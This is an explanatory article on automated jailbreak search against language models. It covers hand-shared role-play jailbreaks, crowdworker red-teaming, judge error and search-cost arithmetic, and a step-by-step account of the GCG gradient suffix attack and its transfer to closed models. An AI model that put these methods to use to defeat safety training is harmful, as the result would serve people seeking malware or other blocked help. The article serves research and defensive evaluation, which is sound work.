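# Automated search as a replacement for human discovery of rare working prompts

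## Rare working prompts and how people found them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safeguards are meant to block. Companies that release chatbots train them to refuse requests for things such as malware and harassment, and many also filter what users send and what the model writes back. These safeguards stop nearly every ordinary phrasing of a forbidden request but miss a few unusual ones. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people searched for the unusual ones by hunch and trial and error, and shared what they found online. Programs now do much of this searching. Some use the model's internals to calculate which words to change, others have a second language model write and revise candidate prompts, and the simplest try thousands of random variations.

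### Why a refusal depends on wording

A language model's developer first pretrains it on an enormous corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then trains it on far less data to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process. The first, competing objectives, arises because training rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for being safe. A prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would go against behavior the model learned more thoroughly. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, which leaves inputs that the model understands but never learned to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, a standard encoding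 that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered some that it refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read Base64, which protected it from this attack.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for this account is indirect, but later work still draws on it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two weaknesses and tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

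How much the wording matters is easiest to see in the 2023 numbers. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. They then tried 28 ways of rewording the requests. Twelve of the 28 got nothing at all out of Claude, and small details decided whether others worked: one technique, which dictated the opening words of the reply, succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and on 6% when a bland greeting replaced those words. Yet for every one of the 32 requests, on both models, at least one of the 28 rewordings worked. On a further 317 requests, which the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, the best three rewordings between them succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. (They counted any on-topic answer as a success,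 whether or not it was accurate.)

An attempt is one candidate prompt sent to the model and the one response that comes back. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. A working prompt is rare when the searcher's p is small, and p depends on where the candidates come from. Working prompts were very rare in 2023 among the phrasings an ordinary user would think of, but not at all rare among 28 phrasings designed by specialists with a theory of how safety training fails.

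Before automation, a small p looked like decent protection because someone had to find the wording by hand, most people would never bother, and the developer could train against any wording that became well known.

### Discovery by hand

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 1,405 jailbreaks among them, from 803 accounts. In the best-known family, which gave the paper its title, a long role-play preamble casts the model as a character to whom the rules do not apply, and the user adds a request. Because the preamble does not depend on the request, a good one can be reused as a template for many requests. A single jailbreak that works across many harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak. The jailbreaks in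 the collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

Sharing and refining jailbreaks was also a search, though a disorganized one. About 79% of the accounts shared a jailbreak once and never again, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The most active account, on Discord, produced 36 over 250 days. Most variants soon disappeared. The successful ones spread from Reddit and Discord to the websites after an average of 23 days, although some Discord groups asked members not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection.

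Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreak prompts on GPT-3.5 and report an average success rate of 0.685, and 0.998 for the best prompt. The average overstates the prompts' effect, because the test questions included topics such as political lobbying and legal opinion, and GPT-3.5 already answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The highest scores are harder to attribute to easy questions. Five prompts scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

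Developers responded by patching known prompts. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts fell below a success rate of 0.1. In the spring of 2023, a single template from one sharing site had worked on 75% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, later ran ten of the site's most popular templates and got average success rates of 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and zero on two Claude models. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that success rates fell. The patches were narrow, though. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate on the patched ChatGPT rose from 0.477 to 0.857. A known template seems to have similar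 variants that also work, and the patch had blocked only some of them.

Companies also paid people to look. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, usually so that the developer can fix them. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks. Most of them earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At those rates, the whole collection would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, a small sum for a company, but the process was slow. The work was as unevenly distributed as on Discord, with about 50 workers producing about 80% of the attacks. In a step that anticipates later methods, the interface showed workers two replies from the model at each turn and asked them to choose the more harmful one. Models answer with some randomness, so a second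 reply gave workers another chance to catch a failure.

Hand discovery therefore protected models less than a small p suggests, because once one persistent person found a working prompt, anyone else could copy and paste it. It did limit the rate of new finds, since somebody had to search again after each patch, and few people were willing and able to do this well. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, then used the findings to build a prototype that generates them automatically.

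### The parts of an automated search

Every automated search has the same four parts. The first is a source of candidate prompts, which may be a table of tokens to swap in, a random scrambler or an attacker model (a language model that writes or revises candidates). The second is the target model, which is the model under attack and any filters around it. The third is a judge, which can be a classifier, another language model or a person, that decides whether each response counts as a success. The fourth is a rule for what to try next, which can be as simple as drawing another candidate or can use everything learned from earlier failures. The search stops when it succeeds or reaches its search budget, a limit on attempts, computation or money. A Reddit user searching by hand does the work of every part except the target model.

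The information a search can use depends on the searcher's access to the model. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how each small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the searcher sees only inputs and outputs, as any paying customer does. A prompt optimized on one model or request sometimes works on another, which is called transfer, so a white-box search on a freely downloadable model can yield prompts that work on a closed one.

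The automatic judge that decides whether a prompt worked deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompts and responses, then compared six automatic judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of cases but wrongly passed 16% of the failures. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly passed only 7% but missed 47% of the real successes. False passes matter more when success is rarer. If one attempt in a thousand works, a judge that wrongly passes one failure in a hundred will produce about ten false finds for every real one. The ratio may be lower in practice, because a flat refusal is easier to recognize than the mixed cases in a test set, but a search for rare events still needs a very good judge or a person to check the hits.

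Researchers usually compare searches on a common set of requests called HarmBench. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote that companies' manual red-teaming could not cover the range of things a model might meet, and that papers on automated methods had used at least nine different test set-ups. One neglected setting, the number of tokens the target model may write before its response is judged, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They fixed it at 512 and assembled 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 involving images. They set aside 100 for tuning methods and 410 for the final test. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judges the responses for everything except copyright, where a program checks for the protected text. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that this judge agrees with people about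 as often as GPT-4 does.

HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it did it badly, such as by writing code that does not run. Separating willingness from competence is sensible for testing refusals, but a HarmBench success does not prove that the attacker got anything useful.

The attack success rate, or ASR, also comes in more than one form. For a single behavior Mazeika and colleagues define it as the share of test prompts that succeed, an average over attempts. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success per request, and the matching measure is ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds:

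$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{1\le i\le N} c_{ij}$$

M is the number of requests, and c is 1 if the judge passes attempt i on request j and 0 otherwise. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the average stays near 1% however long the search runs, while ASR@N keeps rising. A safety report that quotes the average can be accurate and still give readers little information about how often a patient attacker would succeed.

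Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every model did poorly against at least one method, though no method worked well on all of them. How robust a model appeared therefore depended heavily on which method was used to attack it.

### Forerunners

Researchers had automated most of this before ChatGPT existed, usually for other purposes. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, altered characters in news articles to make a classifier mislabel their topics. HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character change from a single gradient computation, rather than running the classifier once for each change. On average, it had to alter only about 4% of an article's characters. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same kind of estimate to find one short string that works when attached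 to any input. Three words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. A string they found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one, and they warned that anyone could use such strings once they were published. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the method for a harmless purpose, which was to write prompts without human guesswork. On sentiment classification, their machine-made prompt read like gibberish but reached 91% accuracy with one model, against 85% for a hand-written prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had already pointed out that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Similarly, a model's refusal of one phrasing doesn't show that it would refuse others.

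*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extended automated search to harmful output from chatbots. One language model wrote questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Of 500,000 generated questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which produced more than 18,000 failures without anyone writing the questions by hand. Training the question writer by reinforcement learning, with offensive replies as the reward, pushed the rate above 40%. It also made the questions monotonous, because the model settled on one theme that worked, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The chatbot was an easy target by later standards, since it was a general text predictor with a written instruction to behave like a polite assistant.

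The older gradient methods at first did badly against chatbots with real safety training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them, letting each change up to 30 tokens to force toxic words out of a model. The better one succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot tuned to avoid such output. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the searches were too weak for their failure to show much about the model, because the same methods also failed on test cases in which brute force guaranteed that a working input existed.

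Better automated methods arrived within the year. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a gradient search to jailbreak Vicuna reliably, and Chao and colleagues used one language model to jailbreak others without human involvement. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since extended, cites 2026 work in which reasoning models acting as attackers reached an overall success rate of 97%.

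This history suggests that automation turns the rarity of working prompts from a barrier into an expense. A person who would have to try a thousand phrasings by hand gives up or never starts, but a program can send all thousand if somebody pays for the computation. In the strongest version of this claim, a low p, the probability that a given phrasing works, protects the defender only by raising the computing bill. That can be right only if p is above zero for the request the attacker cares about, the judge recognizes a success, and the target model keeps answering. A company may block an account after noticing a thousand near-identical refused requests from it.

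## How rarity becomes a search cost

Suppose that every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The first success then comes on attempt k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, since k − 1 failures must come before it. This is the geometric distribution, which Hughes, Price and colleagues used in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) to forecast the results of long searches from shorter ones.

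The average length of a search, m, follows from a short argument. The searcher always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the searcher is back at the start with m attempts still to go on average. So

$$m = 1 + (1-p)\,m, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m = \frac{1}{p}$$

The average isn't a safe budget, because about 37% of searches for a rare success need more than 1/p attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and a searcher who wants to keep that risk down to d needs

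$$n = \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/d)}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is very nearly 3, so the budget is three times the average. At an assumed price of $0.001 per attempt, the bills are:

| p | Average attempts | Average cost | Cost for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $1 | about $3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | about $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | $1 billion | about $3 billion |

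If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, a developer who ran 100 tests would see no successes nine times in ten, yet an attacker would expect to pay a dollar to find one. This expected cost grows only in proportion to rarity, so training that makes successes ten times rarer raises it tenfold. An increase from $1 to $10 deters almost nobody, though one from $1,000 to $10,000 might deter some attackers.

Attempts can be independent only if something varies between them, whether through randomness in the model's answers, changes to the prompt, or both. Hughes and colleagues sent unmodified requests 500 times at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next token, and the success rate stayed flat for every model but one. Resending the same prompt under those conditions mostly produces the same refusal.

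If the prompts differ, so do their chances of success, and the probability of at least one success becomes

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where p_i is the chance for prompt i. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this formula to estimate what a model will do over a very large number of queries. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest chances. An attacker therefore gains more from finding one of those prompts than from repeating a mediocre one, which raises the question of how to find them.

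### Blind and guided search

The 1/p cost applies to blind search, in which a failure gives no hint about what to try next. Suppose a working prompt depends on 20 two-way choices and only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations works. Random guessing then takes about a million attempts on average and costs about $1,000. If the searcher can see whether each choice is right, trying both options for each one takes at most 40 attempts and costs at most four cents. The working prompt is equally rare in both cases, so the cost of finding it depends on how much the searcher can learn from failures as well as on its rarity.

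A refusal normally reveals very little about how close a prompt came to working. A prompt with 19 of the 20 choices right may get the same refusal as a prompt with none right. Jones and colleagues note that a single output shows only whether the behavior occurred, while the probability that a prompt produces it can take any value between 0 and 1.

When successes are rare, sending each prompt many times to compare success counts takes more attempts than getting a success. Distinguishing a prompt that works once in 1,000 attempts from one that works twice as often takes roughly 10,000 attempts on each. By then, even the worse prompt would have succeeded about ten times, though the search needed only one success.

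Guided methods therefore construct a graded signal from something cheaper:

- If the searcher can see the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, one pass through the model is enough to calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even when the model would almost never write it. Jones and colleagues measured most of their probabilities in this way.
- The gradient search of Zou and colleagues, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes it, changes tokens to make an affirmative reply more likely.
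- In the method of Chao and colleagues, an attacker model reads the target's response and a judge's verdict before it revises the prompt.
- Hughes and colleagues tried each candidate prefix, a reusable passage placed before a request, on four requests at once. A prefix that worked on two of the four was visibly better than one that worked on none.

All of these signals are proxies for success, and a search can improve them without getting closer to a useful answer. Jones and colleagues warn that the probability of one specific answer may not match the probability of useful instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks during optimization and found that human ratings of the responses' harmfulness stayed roughly level. This evidence is limited because people rated only responses that an automatic judge had already passed. The attacks could have produced more such responses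 over time without making each one more harmful.

A guided trial also takes more compute than a blind one, because it requires computing gradients or running an attacker model. Guidance reduces the total compute when it cuts the number of trials by a larger factor than it raises the compute per trial. In the 20-choice example, it would still do so if a guided trial took 20,000 times as much compute as a blind one.

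### What judge errors do to the bill

So far the searcher has recognized every success for free. Suppose instead that a program makes 100,000 attempts at p = 0.001, and that its judge wrongly passes 2% of failures and misses 25% of successes:

| | Number | Flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 75 |
| Failures | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,073 |

Only 3.6% of the flagged responses are real. These error rates are close to those of a good current judge. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their automatic judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. (People took a second look only at the cases where judge and label disagreed, which could only help the judge. The rates before that were 2.9% and 28.5%.)

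Of those 600 responses, the judge passed 196, and 188 of these were real successes. But 246 of the 600 were real, so that share is a poor guide to a search in which only one response in 1,000 is real (p = 0.001). The false-positive rate is a more useful measure. If the judge misses 25% of real successes, its false-positive rate in such a search would have to be about 0.075% for even half of the responses it passes to be real. Timm and colleagues' sample included 200 randomly chosen responses from two models that almost never complied, and the judge wrongly passed two of those responses. This 1% rate is better than the assumed 2% but still about 13 times too high.

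More attempts don't fix this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for the chance that a search of N attempts ends with a real success, if it picks at random among the responses its judge accepted:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both successful and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the result levels off at a/s, the judge's precision. In the example, a is 0.00075 and s is about 0.0207, so the ceiling is 3.6%. A program that stops at its first accepted response will make about 48 attempts on average, spend five cents, and nearly always return a false positive.

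Misses do much less damage. They act like a lower p, so a searcher can make up for them by paying for more attempts. Missing 25% of successes raises the average from 1,000 attempts to 1,333. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same distinction for programs that generate code until it passes a set of tests. But the extra expense is large when a judge misses most successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three general-purpose language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of real jailbreaks. At 6%, a search needs nearly 17 times as many attempts before the judge detects a success.

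*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that, on mathematical problems, the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed the automatic check, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. A searcher doesn't know p in advance, but a long run of failures suggests that p is low for this request, and false passes do the most damage when p is low.

The same problem can distort published success rates. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, random variation ranked first among the attacks by raw score, but last once the scores were multiplied by the judge's precision. It had used up to 10,000 attempts per request, giving the judge up to 10,000 chances to be wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. In the example above, a searcher would need about 81 flagged responses to be 95% sure that at least one was real, and would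 still have to work out which were real.

### Rechecking

Somebody therefore has to check the flagged responses. Hughes and colleagues reviewed all of theirs by hand. If a person takes a minute over each and costs $30 an hour, the 2,073 responses in the example cost about $1,040 to check, ten times as much as the 100,000 attempts that produced them. Each real success then costs about $15, of which $1.33 pays for attempts. Automatic judging also adds to the cost. For the cheapest models that Hughes and colleagues attacked, it accounted for 95% of the total, and at that ratio a $0.001 response costs $0.02 including judging.

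If a second automatic judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 1,998 false passes to 40 and keep 56 of the 75 real successes. A person would then have only 96 responses to read, and the cost per real success would fall below $3.

Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test. A majority vote can even make matters worse when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found this on the mathematics test but not on a set of science questions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise reports requests on which several safety judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A second judge saves money to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first, and the only way to measure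 that difference is to compare both judges with human labels.

### Paying for each request or paying once

The costs above are for a single request. An attacker who searches separately for each of 500 requests pays 500 times, and the resulting prompts are not very reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again for the same requests, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time.

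A universal jailbreak has a different cost structure. Let F be the one-time cost of finding it, c the price of an attempt and q its success rate per attempt once found. For M requests, the expected costs are

$$\text{separate searches: } M\,\frac{c}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{universal jailbreak: } F + M\,\frac{c}{q}$$

Since q is far larger than p, the universal jailbreak becomes cheaper after about Fp/c requests. Suppose the jailbreak costs $1,000 to find (F) and each attempt costs $0.001 (c). If separate searches succeed once in 1,000 attempts (p), the jailbreak pays for itself after about 1,000 requests. If they succeed once in 100,000, it does so after about ten. The harder a model is to break one request at a time, the sooner a universal jailbreak pays for itself. People who copy it from the finder don't pay F.

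Timm and colleagues estimate F roughly as the product of the price per attempt, the number of candidates tried before one works, and the number of attempts spent on each candidate. They count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Confirming that takes about 103 attempts, enough to distinguish a true rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. Most candidates have little chance of passing, so the attacker in their model first tries each on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, this screen cut the median estimate across five areas from $925 to $164. The estimate rises when the successful candidates are near-copies, because they succeed and fail together and the pool holds fewer distinct ideas than its size suggests.

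Judge errors also have a different effect here. If a judge passes 2% of failures at random, a useless candidate has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of collecting four false passes out of eight. The false positives that overwhelm a search on a single request almost disappear, unless the judge consistently passes failures from a particular style of prompt. Misses become the larger problem. If the 23.6% miss rate applied evenly, a prompt that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar, so Timm and colleagues have probably undercounted such prompts.

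A reusable prefix can fall between the two cases if it raises p for every request but is too weak to count as universal. With one such prefix, Hughes and colleagues needed a few hundred attempts per request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach a success rate that had taken 6,000 attempts without it.

### What has to be true

The calculation needs p to be above zero. Jones and colleagues found many prompts that almost always drew refusals but occasionally succeeded, in fewer than 1% of samples, including jailbreaks that seemed not to work at all. For a model without filters, p is almost never exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small. But a rate of one in a trillion is too low to help an attacker, and a filter that blocks every harmful answer to a request does bring p to zero. Failed searches can't distinguish a very small p from zero.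 Rearranging the confidence formula shows that if none of n independent candidates works, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For models on which they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues therefore report only a minimum cost of about $14,200, assuming one exists.

Using a single p is also a simplification, because some requests are far harder than others and an average can hide a group of requests that almost never succeed.

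The assumption that answers are easy to check is a strong one. Timm and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were accurate, and an attacker without the expertise to check may act on a wrong one. Stroebl and colleagues calculated how unreliable checking affects repeated sampling on programming tasks. When a wrong answer carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and could be zero for a weak model.

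Finally, the 1/p estimate includes only the price of a failed attempt, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out companies' closed models partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended.

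## Gradient-based search for suffixes

An attacker who runs the search on their own hardware doesn't risk losing an account. The search requires a model whose weights anyone can download, and with those weights the attacker can measure how close the model came to complying even when it refuses. The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG leaves the request unchanged and optimizes a suffix, a string of tokens placed after it. If the real target is a closed model, the attacker sends it only the finished suffix, so its developer never sees the hundreds of thousands of candidates that failed.

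### The objective

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a particular short phrase, one that agrees to help and restates the request. It targets only the opening because a harmful answer can take countless forms. Zou and colleagues expected a model that had begun this way to go on to answer the request. They included the restatement because a suffix could make an agreeable first word more likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

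Write x with indices 1 to n for the tokens of the prompt, including the suffix, and x* for the H tokens of the desired opening. A language model gives each next token a probability that depends on everything before it, so the probability of the whole opening is a product. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^*_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(x^*_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^*_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

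A prompt with a loss of 20 would get the model to produce the opening about once in 485 million tries, and one with a loss of 10 about once in 22,000. Both prompts would draw refusals, but the loss shows that the second is far closer to working.

### One round of the search

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and started from an arbitrary string. Each round changes one token:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every suffix token. The model receives a token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the model estimates how the loss would change if any other token took that place.
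2. For each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random from these swaps.
4. Run the model on each candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, write the estimate in the first step as

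$$\Delta_j(v) = -\nabla_{e_{z_j}}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\,(e_v - e_{z_j})$$

where z_j is the current token at position j, v is a possible replacement, and e is a token's one-hot vector. GCG adopts the best candidate even if its loss is higher than that of the suffix it replaces, which can carry the search out of a dead end.

AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues' 2020 method, works almost the same way as GCG but picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. This difference matters a great deal on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, a harder model. With the same number of candidates per round, a GCG suffix worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, while an AutoPrompt suffix worked on 35%.

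### Why the gradient is only a guide

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, such as making a token 1% more like another one. Real prompts can't contain such mixtures, so a swap replaces the whole token, and the gradient's linear estimate of the loss may be inaccurate for a change that large. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps and chooses among them by their exact loss.

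*ADAPT* (2026) used GCG for a different purpose, to find text that strongly activates chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and measured how accurately the gradient ranks token swaps. Among the swaps that helped, high-ranked tokens were hardly more common than low-ranked ones, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top of the ranking. The gradient also underestimated many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

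Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens. They tested prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass. Like the random version, it can tolerate inaccurate suggestions because the search still uses the exact loss to choose which swap to keep.

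If these results hold for jailbreaks in general, GCG works mostly because of the exact loss, and an attacker without access to gradients would do almost as well with token probabilities alone. But the random-token test covered only two groups of tasks on one model.

### How much of the space the search covers

Vicuna, one of the open chatbots that Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The number of possible 20-token suffixes is therefore

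$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3\times 10^{90}$$

GCG evaluates 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, which is about one in every 5 × 10^84 possible suffixes. Trying every single-token change to one suffix would take about 640,000 evaluations, two and a half times as many as the whole run. A blind search would be infeasible if working suffixes were anywhere near as rare as one in 10^90. GCG's success does not show how rare they are, because the number of evaluations a guided search needs does not have to grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the fraction of suffixes that work.

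Gradient-based search is inexpensive on small models. Hofer and colleagues ran 800 rounds with 256 candidates each in about 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor, which would cost about $4.50 at an assumed $3 an hour. Optimizing one injection for 18 tasks at once took about 22 hours, or about $66. These figures are for models with about 4 billion parameters, and larger models cost more.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the original attack at 513,000 model evaluations over two models, five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers need. They proposed measuring an attacker's strength by the number of evaluations it can run, and argued that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the number an attack needs. This is close to measuring the rarity of working prompts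 by the compute needed to find them.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 requests and jailbroke Vicuna 7B on 99 of them and Llama 2 7B Chat on 56. In a stricter test, the model had to output an exact harmful string, and GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2.

The search can also look for a universal suffix, which works on many requests. It begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Each round sums the gradients and losses over the requests included so far, and can also sum them over several models if those models divide text into the same tokens. With 25 requests, the resulting suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% to Llama 2.

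On Llama 2, one suffix shared across 25 requests worked on 84% of new requests, while separate suffixes worked on 56% of the requests they were made for. Perhaps 25 requests give a steadier signal than one. The shared search also takes no more computation than 25 separate searches, and reusing its suffix on later requests takes almost none.

Zou and colleagues next sent suffixes made on open models to closed ones. The table gives success rates on 388 new requests:

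| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 figures are generous because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Telling the model to open with an agreeable phrase, the hand-written version of the same idea, worked on only 6% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 13% with GPT-4. Rewording by hand still helped where the suffixes had failed with GPT-3.5. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of those requests and got nearly all of them through.

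The high success rates on GPT-3.5 may be partly due to a lucky choice of substitute model. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, and Zou and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and others trained to imitate it. As the search went on, success on closed models rose and then fell, even though the loss on the open models stayed low. The suffix was probably fitting quirks of the open models.

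### Why some suffixes transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of universal transfer on 13 open models. They measured how much suffixes raised the success rate above that of the plain request, and they judged success with a safety classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched strings. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. Transfer among the open models was inconsistent. Suffixes made on Vicuna and Guanaco produced no increase, on average, on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B.

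Those three models had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers were much easier to break, even when they refused plain requests just as reliably. Preference training also made direct attacks harder. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes for such models, not that none exist.

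Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four open models. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each model. Their main tool was the refusal direction v, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less common. The "push" of a suffix is how far it moves the activations a back along this direction:

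$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}},\,v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}},\,v\rangle$$

Suffixes with a strong push transferred best, and requests that started less far along the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were found for but worked on others.

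Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on the weaker Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. If this holds more widely, it would put attackers at a disadvantage, because they usually have to make suffixes on a small open model and use them against a better-defended closed one.

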